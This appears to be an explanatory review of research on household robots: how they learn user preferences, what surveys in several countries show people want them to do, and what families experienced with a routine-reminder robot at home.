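Li, Jiao and colleagues built a benchmark for chores in which personal preferences matter. They took 15 activities in 22 scenarios from BEHAVIOR-1K, covering tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, with 1,596 objects. Each type of task comes with a preference, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. Their system learns preferences from spoken or typed instructions and from adjustments, such as someone moving an object the robot has put down. A language model records the preferences as text and condenses them into more general ones when the text grows too long. Separate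 software checks for collisions and unstable stacks.

In table-tidying tests with five to ten everyday objects, the preference the model learned had a similarity of 0.86 to the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the part of the prompt about learning preferences, the same model reached 0.39. The gap was much smaller when the model applied a preference in a new scene, where it scored 93 with that part of the prompt and 89 without it. Plans became less logical as the number of objects grew, although the system used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2025. To evaluate the results, Li, Jiao and colleagues combined measured features with ratings from people who judged from pictures whether the result met the stated preference. The researchers had written those preferences, so a high score is weak evidence that the robot would satisfy a household with its own preferences.

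TidyBot's scenarios and those of Li, Jiao and colleagues model user preferences, but they take the preferences as given. *RoboTidy*, a 2025 benchmark with 500 simulated homes, is therefore too sweeping when it says that current tidying benchmarks fail to model user preferences.

Newer systems address more specific problems. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons for how people arrange objects: practical use of space, habit and convenience, keeping related things together, and common sense. A robot that used these reasons could tell its owner why it chose a drawer. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) combines a small model of one user's preferences with a language model, which it uses when the small model is uncertain. The system can also decide not to place an object. Its benchmark was generated by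 a language model, so it may miss the odder habits of real homes.

PARAssist learns which tasks a person wants help with. Its cameras and microphones record what the user does, and a vision-language model estimates the physical and mental demands of each task. The system compares tasks that the user does alone with tasks that the user hands to the robot. When a request is vague, it lists possible tasks and multiplies two scores for each:

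```
overall score = relevance to the situation × likelihood that this user wants help
```

In one example, a university receptionist tells the robot to "assist the student". The receptionist has tended to ask for help with tasks that involve walking, so the robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom. The user makes the final choice. Aliasghari and Nejat found that the suggestions could match the demands of tasks the user had previously asked for help with. But earlier requests are an imperfect guide to preferences. Someone may carry their own laundry because they enjoy it, don't trust the robot with it, or never knew the robot could help. The method also requires the robot to watch its user and record conversations with other people.

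### Preferences the robot cannot represent

A robot can learn only preferences that its features or list of goals can express. In the cup example, the person might have been reaching for a sugar bowl behind the red cup. After two movements, the robot would still give the red cup a 96% probability, because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the goals on its list.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, give the example of a wheelchair-mounted arm whose list of tasks includes nothing involving the fridge. The user steers the arm towards the fridge door every day, but after weeks the robot is no better at identifying the goal than it was at the start, because more evidence does not help when the right goal is missing from the list.

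A robot that learns from corrections can learn something false if its model lacks the feature the user is trying to correct. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that tilts a coffee mug. The user pushes its hand to keep the mug upright, but the robot can only learn preferences about distance from the table. The push also changes the hand's height slightly, so the robot concludes that the user wants a different height. Further pushes send the estimate back and forth, and the arm starts to oscillate.

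The test that Bobu and colleagues propose for this problem uses β, which most systems fix in advance. Their robot estimates β together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look efficient, β comes out high. If the person looks erratic under every set of weights, the robot should suspect that its features are incomplete:

```
for every θ:  most likely β < chosen threshold
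```

For a push, the robot compares the person's effort with the smallest effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

```
β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²))
```

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose k / 2λ equals 1. If a push of 3.1 units does a job that needed 3, β is about 1.6. If a mostly sideways push of 5 units does the same job, β is about 0.06, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. When β is that low, the robot makes little or no change to its weights.

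Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, who corrected a robot carrying a cup. The researchers told participants what the correct behaviour was, so that everyone had the same target. When the robot had the relevant feature, the new method did about as well as the usual one. When the feature was missing, the robot's final behaviour was significantly closer to correct with the new method, and participants reported less unwanted learning. They did not find the robot significantly better at understanding what they wanted or at completing the task. This is to be expected, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but cannot supply the missing feature.

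The test can fail to detect a missing feature when that feature is correlated with one the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly showed low confidence in every explanation. From another, some people's paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop, so it would have behaved well only until somebody moved the laptop.

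Adding more features makes detection harder, because a richer model is more likely to contain some wrong explanation that fits. The robot then needs more varied evidence to rule it out. This seems likely to affect language-model systems too, since they can put almost any preference into words and find a neat rule for almost any set of examples. The rule about light and dark clothes, for example, would fit its examples perfectly even if it were wrong.

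A low β may also mean that the robot lacks a feature or that its model of how people act is wrong, and the method cannot tell which. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows that methods which assume noisily rational choices can fail when people are still learning what they like. Someone with a new robot may spend months learning this. Even if the robot identified their preferences correctly, preferences might not be the right target.

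It is also unclear what a robot should do once it detects a gap. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification or, in some assistive settings, ignore the correction. Ignoring the correction prevents an accidental bump from changing the learned weights, but if the owner pushed the arm away from the castle, the robot would still move towards it. Asking is safer, though a robot with no feature for "something a child is proud of" may be unable to identify what to ask about.

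Jonnavittula and Losey's robot combines its own movements with the user's joystick commands, and gives the user more control when the current movements don't resemble anything in its records. Between sessions it retrains on what the user did, so that it can help with a new task after enough repetitions. In simulations and a user study, it matched existing methods on goals they already had and outperformed methods based on imitation on new tasks. Because it learns from repetition, it is better suited to everyday tasks, such as opening a fridge, than to something a child may build only once, such as a particular castle.

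## What do people say they want household robots to do?

Surveys give makers and researchers some guidance on what household robots should do. People in several countries say they want robots to clean floors and move heavy things, but their answers about cooking and about caring for people vary widely. These are stated preferences, usually about machines that the respondents had to imagine.

### The BEHAVIOR-1K survey

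Li and colleagues built the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark around a survey of what people want a robot to do for them. They started with 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, then added titles from the how-to website WikiHow and filtered the list to 2,090 activities. For each one, respondents had to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you" from 1 ("less beneficial") to 10 ("most beneficial"). Because of those labels, some people may have rated how useful a robot would be rather than how much they wanted one.

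Each questionnaire covered 50 activities, and each activity received 50 ratings. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor received the highest ratings, and recreation such as playing games received the lowest. The average rating was 5.16, but respondents' own averages ranged from 1.9 (wanting a robot for almost nothing on their list) to 9.3 (wanting one for almost everything).

The respondents were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 75% were white, 55.5% were men and fewer than 6% reported a disability. Li and colleagues repeated four questions in every questionnaire and rejected people who answered the repeats inconsistently. In a pilot, replacing "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" made no significant difference to the ratings. People may therefore have been rating how much they disliked the chore, with little thought about the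 machine that would do it.

Li and colleagues also didn't ask about activities with other people or live animals, because the benchmark leaves them out. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people want a robot to bathe a parent, mind a child or feed a dog.

Li and colleagues count 1,461 different respondents, but *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,949 participants for the same survey, and neither paper explains the difference. With 50 activities per questionnaire and 50 ratings per activity, the survey needed about 2,090 questionnaires, so some of the 1,461 people must have completed more than one. The higher figure may count questionnaires instead of people, but this is a guess.

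### Saving time or avoiding unpleasant work

Makers often sell household machines as time-savers. Ray and colleagues tested whether people most want to automate the activities that take the most time or the ones that feel worst. They compared the BEHAVIOR-1K ratings with the 2021 American Time Use Survey and its wellbeing module, in which people rate how they felt during three of the previous day's activities. To match the datasets, they grouped the robot survey's tasks into broader categories. For example, they counted changing the sheets as interior cleaning.

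They then ranked the categories on each measure and compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows each measure's correlation with the wish for a robot. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

| Measure | Everyone | Women | Men | Middle income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
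| Happiness | −0.36* | −0.27 | −0.36* | −0.29* |
| Pain | 0.30* | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.32* | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.31* |
| Sadness | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Tiredness | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The time people spent on an activity had almost no relationship with how much they wanted a robot to do it. They wanted robots more for activities that made them less happy or caused them more pain. Stress was the only significant predictor for women, and low happiness was the only one for men. Low happiness and low meaningfulness were both significant predictors for people on middle incomes, but no predictor was significant for people on low or high incomes.

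Men gave laundry and sewing higher priority for automation than women did, while women gave higher priority to repairs, lawn care and heating. Men were keener than women to automate the activities on which men spent relatively little time (rho −0.42). Ray and colleagues suggest that people may simply want someone or something else to do these jobs.

These results are weak evidence about motives. A rho of −0.36 means the happiness ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of wishes. Ray and colleagues calculated 42 correlations across the seven measures and six groups, and they mention no correction for the number of tests. About two of the 42 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if nothing were related. Six had p-values that low, but none would pass the simplest correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided by 42. The difference between women and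 men on stress could plausibly be due to chance too, because each ranking contains only about 50 activities.

The wishes and the feelings also come from different people. Mopping may make the average person unhappy, but the people who most want a robot to mop could be those who never mop. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe activities, not individuals. Only 2% of the robot survey's participants, about 39 people, had high incomes. Each gave 50 ratings, so as a group they supplied roughly one rating per task.

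Part of the link with happiness may also just reflect the difference between leisure and chores, because the full ranking includes activities such as sport, which people enjoy and would hardly give to a robot. Ray and colleagues also averaged time over the whole population. Golf takes about three hours on a day when someone plays but averages 0.02 hours across everybody, and a long chore that few people do would likewise count as a short one.

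People do mention time when researchers ask for their reasons. Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, surveyed 400 people online in South Korea, half in their 20s and 30s and half in their 50s and 60s. Saving time was the most common reason for liking home robots, with 316 selections, followed by saving effort with 268. But the list of reasons did not include disliking the chore, and only three people wrote in their own reason, so the Korean answers do not contradict the American correlations.

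### A divided public in Germany

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,159 people aged 16 and over in June and early July 2026. Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that 48% could imagine using a humanoid robot at home and 47% could not, a difference within the 3-point margin of error. More people chose "definitely not" (27%) than "definitely" (18%).

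Those who were open to a humanoid mostly wanted help with everyday chores:

| Task | Share of people open to a humanoid |
|---|---|
| Tidying up | 87% |
| Putting away shopping | 77% |
| Cleaning | 73% |
| Setting the table | 67% |
| Loading and unloading the dishwasher | 64% |
| Cooking | 60% |
| Looking after pets | 58% |
| Supporting people who need care | 55% |
| Repairs | 54% |
| Gardening | 51% |
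| Washing or folding laundry | 49% |
| First aid in an emergency | 40% |

These percentages look higher than they would for the whole population because only the 557 people who were open to a humanoid answered this question, according to *Smart Home 2026*, Bitkom's slides on the survey (Rohleder, 2026). The 87% who would let one tidy up make up about 42% of the full sample, and the 60% who would let one cook make up about 29%.

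Of all respondents, 53% feared that a humanoid would mean giving up control in their own home, and 46% would find one in the house creepy. While 41% thought a humanoid would be a real relief in daily life, 48% would use one only for simple tasks such as cleaning.

Another German survey, GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier Sind die Roboter* (2025), found a similar split without asking about humanoids. Of roughly 1,300 people surveyed online, about 36% could imagine a robot supporting them within five to ten years and 37% could not. Yet 67% expected household robots to have a positive influence on their own lives, which suggests that many people like the idea of robots more than the prospect of relying on one.

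In the United States, YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025) reports that 38% of 1,247 adults wanted a robot to help with household tasks. It also gives figures of 93% for cleaning floors, 87% for dishwashing and 86% for laundry, but does not state who answered. These figures probably cover only the people who wanted a robot, since most of the sample did not. Laundry ranked near the top in this survey but near the bottom in Bitkom's, so the order of chores is not the same everywhere.

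### What older adults would hand over

Plans for household robots often include older people, but few took part in the online surveys. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 385 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. Participants imagined a robot that could do household tasks as well as a person, then rated 48 tasks from 1 (only a human should help) to 5 (only a robot should help), with 3 meaning no preference.

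On average, participants leaned towards a robot for 33 of the tasks, including moving heavy objects (3.80), cleaning windows (3.76) and cleaning floors (3.73). They leaned towards a human for entertaining guests (2.70) and even more for deciding which medicine to take (2.11), but they would rather have a robot remind them to take it (3.54). So participants could be open to a robot's help with a task without wanting it to make decisions about the task.

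None of the participants had used a robot before, and Lee and colleagues did not show them one. The researchers also recruited in public places, which would miss many people who rarely leave home.

For *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) visited 11 people aged 67 to 94 at home and asked about tasks in the rooms where they do them. Most wanted physical help, such as making the bed, ironing or scrubbing hard-to-reach places. They were less interested in conversation or reminders, though some thought these might help people with dementia. One man did not want a robot to feed his dog because he talks to the dog at mealtimes, which he sees as their social time. A questionnaire might record feeding a pet as a short, repetitive chore and miss his reason for doing it himself.

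### Cooking

Answers about cooking depend heavily on the question. In the BEHAVIOR-1K data, Ray and colleagues found that food and drink preparation ranked last among household activities for automation, although people spend more time on it than on any other. Cleaning the kitchen afterwards ranked high. In Hong Kong, cooking was the only chore for which all three groups, from independent to dependent, preferred a human. In Germany, by contrast, 60% of those open to a humanoid would let it cook.

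These findings conflict less than they seem to, because cooking tends to rank below cleaning even where most respondents are willing to let a robot do it. Bitkom's respondents could accept as many tasks as they liked, and cooking still came sixth of the seven everyday chores. In Yoo and Kim's survey, preparing meals scored 3.58 out of 5 among younger people and 3.50 among older people, and ranked 12th of 20 chores in both groups.

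People's answers also depend on what they compare the robot with. Participants in Hong Kong chose between a robot and a human helper, who might be a daughter or a wife, while Bitkom did not ask people to choose between the robot and another cook. Lee and colleagues point to the importance of properly prepared food in Chinese culture and to doubts that a standardised machine could produce it.

"Cooking" also covers both deciding what to eat and preparing it. In *Sketching the Future*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) asked 48 people in Atlanta to draw or make collages of their ideal home robot, ignoring technical limits. Cooking came up 12 times, more often than washing dishes or vacuuming. But when participants explained their designs, they wanted to create their own recipes and leave jobs such as boiling and grilling to the robot. Similarly, some of Ajaykumar and Huang's participants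 would let a robot chop vegetables but not choose the ingredients. A survey with a single item called "cooking" cannot separate these wishes, and a maker who relied on it might build a robot that plans meals for people who only wanted help preparing them.

### Caring for people

The answers about care differ even more. Hexagon, a measurement and automation company, commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries in late 2025. Respondents chose between a human and a robot for specific workplace tasks, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules*. In the British results, reported in TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*, about 82% wanted humans to look after sick, elderly and young people, and only 5% would choose a robot caregiver.

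Other surveys have found far more support. In 2017, 41% of Americans said they would be interested in a robot caregiver, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward robot caregivers*. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* describes a large survey by the university's researchers in which most people were willing to use home-care robots.

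| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | UK adults | Human or robot to care for sick, elderly and young people? | 82% human, 5% robot |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Interested in a robot caregiver? | 41% yes |
| YouGov | US adults, probably those interested in a robot | Interested in help with elderly or child care? | 55% yes |
| Bitkom | Germans open to a humanoid | Could you imagine it supporting people who need care? | 55% yes |

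Someone could choose a human in the first survey and say yes in the other three without contradicting themselves. They may prefer a human carer but accept a robot if nobody is available, or want a robot to lift a patient while a nurse does everything else. The surveys also differ in who answered. Bitkom's 55% is about 26% of its full sample, because people who had already ruled out a humanoid did not answer the question.

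Preferences also depend on how much care people need. Lee and colleagues found the largest difference on bathing. Older people who could look after themselves rated it 1.86, strongly preferring a human. Those who were partly dependent on others rated it 3.37, and the most dependent rated it 3.56, both leaning towards a robot. Designers who asked only healthy people might conclude that nobody wants a bathing robot. However, all three groups preferred a human to help them eat.

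Lee and colleagues suspect that the dependent participants did not have enough people to help them, but that may be only part of the reason. In the interview study *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants*, the people who received the most hours of care were more willing to give tasks to a robot. They and other participants talked about the freedom of being alone and of deciding what to do and when. Someone who has plenty of help may still be tired of having another person in the bathroom. But not everyone who needs help wants it from a robot. One of Ajaykumar and Huang's participants refused robot help with bathing because her husband used to help her and she did not want the memories.

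### What a stated wish can show

Surveys are fairly good evidence about which chores people would like to stop doing. Cleaning floors came at or near the top in the BEHAVIOR-1K, YouGov, South Korean and Hong Kong surveys, despite their different questions and samples. The surveys are weaker evidence about whether people would accept a particular robot. Participants in Hong Kong imagined one that worked as well as a human, and the BEHAVIOR-1K question did not mention price, noise, speed or cameras. A person who gives "scrub the bathroom floor" a 10 may still reject a robot that takes three hours and needs help when it gets stuck.

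General questions can also produce different answers from specific ones. Yoo and Kim's respondents rated their willingness to use a robot for "personal care" at 3.56 out of 5, but the seven tasks in that category, such as bathing and shaving, averaged about 3.05. For leisure and companionship, the category scored lower than its tasks, at 3.46 compared with about 3.71. A company could make demand look stronger or weaker by choosing how specific its questions are.

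People can also approve of a robot without intending to use it. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compared caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Those in Mexico and Chile rated care robots favourably on most measures but were less likely to say they would use them, perhaps because they doubted the robots would work in their local health systems.

Letting people write their own requests avoids some of the limits of a fixed list. For *PAIR* (2026), 129 people wrote requests for an imagined robot that could move around the home, handle objects and control smart devices. About 60% of the requests required the robot to act physically or perceive something, not just send commands to devices. But the researchers told participants to include appliances or sensors, so this method also influenced what people asked for.

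Asking people what they would pay for a robot makes their wishes more concrete, though the money is still hypothetical. Bitkom's *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026) reports that 28% of Germans would pay at least 5,000 euros for a humanoid household robot; respondents were pricing whatever robot they had in mind. *Bitkom* (Lauer, 2026), a Reuters report on the same survey, quotes Bitkom's head, Bernhard Rohleder, calling this willingness to pay remarkable for a device that does not exist yet.

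Familiarity with robots may make people more comfortable having one at home. CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving* reports from the Hexagon survey that 30% of British adults had encountered a robot in real life and 32% would be comfortable with one at home, compared with 75% and 63% in China. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and meeting a robot in a restaurant does little to prepare someone for living with one.

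## What happens when a robot built to support a family moves in?

Surveys can only record what people imagine wanting from a robot. In the reminder study by Xu and colleagues, ten families living near an American university helped plan what a robot would do in their homes, and eight of them then had it for about four days. The robot was designed to support family routines, the things a household does at about the same time or in the same order each day, such as brushing teeth before bed.

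### Why researchers chose routines

One reason to support family routines is children's wellbeing. *Family Routines and Rituals* (Spagnola and Fiese, 2007), a review that Xu and colleagues cite, links family routines to children's language, schoolwork and social skills. These links don't prove that routines help, because calmer families may find routines easier to keep.

Selman and Dilworth-Bart (2025), in *Reciprocal longitudinal relations between child routines and parenting*, used mothers' reports on 2,353 children at ages three and five to test whether routines predicted later disobedience or the reverse. More routines at three predicted less disobedience at five, but disobedience at three did not predict fewer routines at five. The effect was tiny. A difference of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in routines went with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in disobedience.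 Stress in parents also predicted fewer routines later, but routines did not predict later stress. A robot that takes work off a tired parent might therefore help routines as much as one that prompts a child, though the link between stress and later routines was also very small.

Penn State reports that in a study of 999 rural, low-income families, children with regular bedtimes and shared meals had slightly fewer behaviour problems, according to their parents. But where parents often yelled or threatened, children with strong routines behaved about as badly as children with weak ones. If this is right, the tone of a reminder matters too, which might give a robot an advantage.

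The other reason has more to do with robots than with children. In *Supporting Long-Term HRI Through Shared Family Routines* (HRI is human-robot interaction), Cagiltay and Mutlu (2024) hope that routines will keep families using robots over the long term, since interest usually fades within months. Researchers and makers have good reason to want this, but a family that stops using its robot may not have lost anything it cares about.

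### The routines parents would hand over

*Robots in Family Routines* (Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Family-Robot Routines Inventory, a list of 48 routines developed to find out which ones a robot might help with. Half involve the family together and half involve one child. In an online survey, 150 American parents rated each routine from 1 to 5 for how often it happened, how important it was "to keeping your family strong", and how helpful a robot could be. The survey described a cat-sized robot that could talk and move around but had trouble holding things.

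| Routine | Average helpfulness of a robot |
|---|---|
| Children study for tests | 3.47 |
| Children have time limits on fun activities | 3.45 |
| Children finish homework or chores before playing | 3.43 |
| Children put their toys away | 3.43 |
| Family does something special at bedtime, such as a goodnight kiss | 1.88 |
| Family goes somewhere special together almost every week | 1.85 |
| Family regularly visits relatives | 1.70 |

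Parents thought a robot would be more useful for getting children to do things than for bringing the family together. Every category of child routine scored higher than every category of family routine. The top scores were only a little above the middle of the scale, and parents disagreed widely.

A routine's importance rating correlated only weakly (0.21) with how helpful parents thought a robot could be, so importance accounted for only about 4% of the variation in helpfulness. The survey's wording may have contributed to this, because "getting this routine done" suits homework better than a visit to grandparents. The survey also left out the children, whose routines scored highest.

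The 20 cards in the reminder study, 16 of them about children, came from the top of this ranking. They therefore reflected where parents thought a robot would be useful, which is different from what families value most.

### Planning the reminders

The researchers visited each family for 60 to 90 minutes. The family chose about five cards and explained how it handled those routines or wanted to handle them. Seven of the ten families chose time limits on fun activities, and six chose the morning routine. Brushing teeth, a regular bedtime and parents planning the week were each chosen by five. Half the families chose planning the week even though only four cards in the deck weren't about children, so a more balanced deck might have produced more reminders for adults.

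The researchers then introduced Temi, a mobile robot with a screen, and worked out with parents and children how it could give reminders. Some family members pretended to be the robot, moving through the house and deciding what it should notice and do. At the end of the visit, the robot mapped the rooms and saved the important places.

Each reminder needed a time range, one or more places, a recipient and a condition, such as a child using a touchscreen. Families also discussed how long the condition should last before the robot spoke, and how often it could repeat itself. They mostly wanted short time ranges because the robot might speak at an irrelevant moment if the range was too long, though too short a range might make it miss the chance to give the reminder.

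One family's plan involved the robot in many parts of domestic life. In the morning, the robot would remind the son to get dressed and take his medicine. In the evening, it would ask about homework and tell him to brush his teeth. It would also ask the parents whether they had rewarded the children for doing well, and occasionally remind the children to be kind to each other.

### How the robot decided to speak

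The same family's homework reminder worked like this:

1. At 6:15 pm, the scheduling software has an active reminder: if the two children are doing homework together, ask whether they want to do it separately.
2. The software sends the robot to the dining table, where this usually happens.
3. The robot arrives and takes a photograph.
4. A small object-detection program, YOLO11, checks the photograph for people and finds two.
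5. The system sends the photograph over the internet to GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, which confirms that two children are doing homework.
6. The robot asks its question.

Checking for people first limited how many pictures left the home. Some reminders required another step before the robot spoke. If it found toys on the floor, for example, it looked for a child first. Reminders that depended only on the time also appeared as a red dot on the screen, so people could open them without waiting for the robot.

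One evening, the children in this family were sitting side by side, grumpy and arguing over their homework, when the robot came over and suggested that they separate. Their mother praised the result. But the plan's only condition was that the children were doing homework together, so the robot would have made the same suggestion if one had been patiently helping the other.

### Four days in eight homes

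The robots gave 77 reminders, not counting any that came up in conversation. Cameras triggered 49 of them, or roughly one and a half per home per day, and people opened the other 28 on the screen. The families' opinions are therefore based on a small number of reminders. Totals varied widely between homes, partly because several robots ran out of power.

Seven of the eight families liked having the robot give reminders as a neutral party, and five said that children took reminders better from it. One mother said the robot spared her from "nagging parent mode". In another family, a girl who would normally have objected to turning off the television laughed instead. The mother of the boy who argued about bedtime liked that the robot never lost its temper. These accounts fit the finding about harsh parenting, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone shouted less.

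It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the robot's ability to move. In one home, a technical problem kept the robot on its charging dock for the whole stay. A parent there still said her son checked in with it, went upstairs and brushed his teeth without being told. A tablet on the kitchen counter might have given that reminder just as well. It couldn't have interrupted the argument over homework, though, and many families enjoyed watching the robot drive around.

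Some reminders were wrong, such as the screen-time warning to a boy with a book and the message that reached a daughter instead of her mother. Xu and colleagues describe these errors but don't count them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Counting the times when the robot should have spoken but didn't would be even harder. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model would probably recognise a book more reliably, but it wouldn't help the robot climb stairs or cross certain carpets.

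Better vision would not have kept the plans up to date either. Five of the eight families departed from their normal schedule during the four days. One girl fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes and cut her violin practice, which the robot was supposed to remind her about. A robot that kept telling her to practise while she was sick would be following the family's plan but not doing what the family now wanted.

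The clearest conflict involved a boy whose reminders from the robot included a limit on screen time. He usually used his iPad in the living room, but during the study he mostly used it upstairs in his room, possibly to avoid the robot. If that was his reason, his choice of room is better evidence of what he wanted than a polite answer in an interview. The robot may also have undermined the limit it was meant to support, because his parents could no longer see how long he was on the iPad.

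His parent concluded that reminders work when the child is basically willing to cooperate and fail when the child wants to get around them. Four families in all pointed out that the robot could not enforce anything. Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents when a reminder fails, but warn that this could change the roles of parent and robot and raise questions about privacy within the family.

### Whose goal did the robot have?

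The families shaped the reminders, but the researchers had already made many of the decisions.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To support routines through reminders | Researchers |
| Which 20 routines to offer | Researchers, using parents' ratings |
| Which routines to work on | Each family |
| When, where and to whom the robot would speak | Each family, with the researchers |
| The robot's body, eyes and ability to chat | Researchers |
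| Buttons for reminders and messages | Researchers, after feedback from families |
| Privacy mode | Researchers |

Children took part in their families' decisions, but the phrase "each family" can hide disagreement within a family. Xu and colleagues don't say who picked which card, and they acknowledge that children's voices are underrepresented in their report. The boy with the iPad probably wasn't the one who wanted a limit on screen time. The robot mostly served goals that parents had for their children, within limits set by the researchers. Those goals may still be good ones, since limiting screen time is an ordinary part of bringing up a child and may be good for the boy.

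Children asked for something different when they had a more open choice. Cagiltay, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Family Perceptions and Design Preferences for an In-Home Robot*, analysed design sessions with six families who had children aged 10 to 12. The researchers first interviewed parents and children separately about the child's life at home, to reduce the parents' influence. Each family then chose activities from those interviews and acted them out with a dollhouse, small figures and a switched-off robot.

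All six families imagined the robot as a playmate, and several children wanted to talk to it as a friend. One boy wanted to tell it about feelings he would never tell a camera, and trusted it not to pass them on. Parents were more interested in an assistant that could read out recipes or explain words. Four parents did not want the robot to prompt them, while another thought it should remind children about homework every few hours. One girl did not want it to lecture her about what she was doing wrong.

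The families generally accepted that parents could overrule children, but Cagiltay and colleagues advised against having the robot impose family rules, and thought it should behave more like a peer who mentions them. The reminder robot came fairly close to this, because it could speak but not punish. If it also told parents when a child ignored it, children might brush their teeth more often. But it would lose the neutrality that made children receptive, and the boy who wanted a confidant would have good reason not to confide in it.

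Through a family robot, parents can learn things a child rarely tells them. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) placed a robot with ten families for about a week to help with school mornings, planning and talk about the school day. Parents could suggest questions for it to ask, then join the conversation or listen from nearby. One father liked learning about school without having to question his daughter. Another said his daughter had told the robot how she did on a test, though she rarely told him about schoolwork. Both fathers saw this as a benefit, but a child might see it as eavesdropping.

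That second father had already disagreed with his daughters about the robot when the family tried a prototype. He asked whether he could stop it from answering questions during homework, and one daughter begged him not to. The robot suggested that she try the work first and ask for help only if she needed it. She was annoyed, and pointed out that she could still ask Google. After the week at home, the girls said their father had made the activities feel like a chore, but that they would probably use some of the same activities now and then on their own terms. They minded having somebody else decide when to do them.

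Families in *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) made a similar point about a robot that let parents and children contact each other remotely, repeatedly comparing it to a baby monitor. The study recommends clear signals when the robot is recording, and easy ways for children to pause it or refuse to be observed. A child with these controls might have less reason to leave the room, though some parents would object that the controls defeat the purpose of a screen-time reminder.

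### How far co-design could go

Co-design fitted the reminders to each home. A company probably would not have guessed that one family wanted two children kept apart during homework, or that another wanted phones put away at meals. But the researchers could not learn from the co-design sessions which parts of a plan would stop working once the robot moved in.

Cagiltay and Mutlu, in *Toward Family-Robot Interactions* (2024), offer a family-centred framework that can help find such problems. It covers the family and its relationships, the robot and its abilities, and the physical setting. People and robots have roles and goals within these, and all three parts change over time. The girl's illness was a change in the family, the stairs were part of the setting, and failed docking was a fault in the robot. Before a robot arrives, designers can use the framework as a checklist to make sure they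 ask what each person wants, but it doesn't include a way to decide whose wishes should count for more.

Cagiltay and Mutlu also screened 198 papers on children and social robots. More than half concerned healthcare. Relatives, usually parents, mostly gave consent or watched, and seldom took part in the interaction. By that standard, the reminder study was unusually inclusive. But it recruited people who had already expressed interest in such research, and most participants were white and from households with above-average incomes. Families with less space, less time or less enthusiasm for robots might have chosen other routines or refused the robot.

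Novelty makes the favourable comments harder to interpret. In the school study, families' use of the robot generally fell within the week. Jokes and dances lost their appeal quickly, while the school activities kept more of theirs. Seven of the ten families said the robot fitted naturally into their day, especially in the morning, when they already had a routine. This somewhat supports building robots around routines. However, a researcher helped keep the robot in step with the family by checking the logs every night and updating schedules by hand.

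Neither study can show that a robot strengthened a family's routines, let alone improved a child's wellbeing. The reminder study relied on interviews at the end and did not measure the routines beforehand. In their 2024 plan for a longer study, Cagiltay and Mutlu proposed to compare three families before and after a robot's stay, using weekly surveys, interviews and logs of how often people took part in the routines. Before the robot arrived, the researchers would survey each family about its routines, collect video diaries, and have a child lead a tour of the home, during which the family could set limits on the robot's use. They would then propose a plan for living with the robot, which the family could customise in co-design sessions. This would let children object to a reminder while the family can still change the plan.

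## Do buyers of household robots get what they want and keep using them?

The families in the reminder study borrowed a robot for four days. Buyers take a bigger risk. Several companies now offer humanoid robots for housework, and the best-known costs $20,000. Few humanoids have reached homes. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026), and 69% of them went to research and education, shows, or government centres that collect training data.

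### What the makers offer

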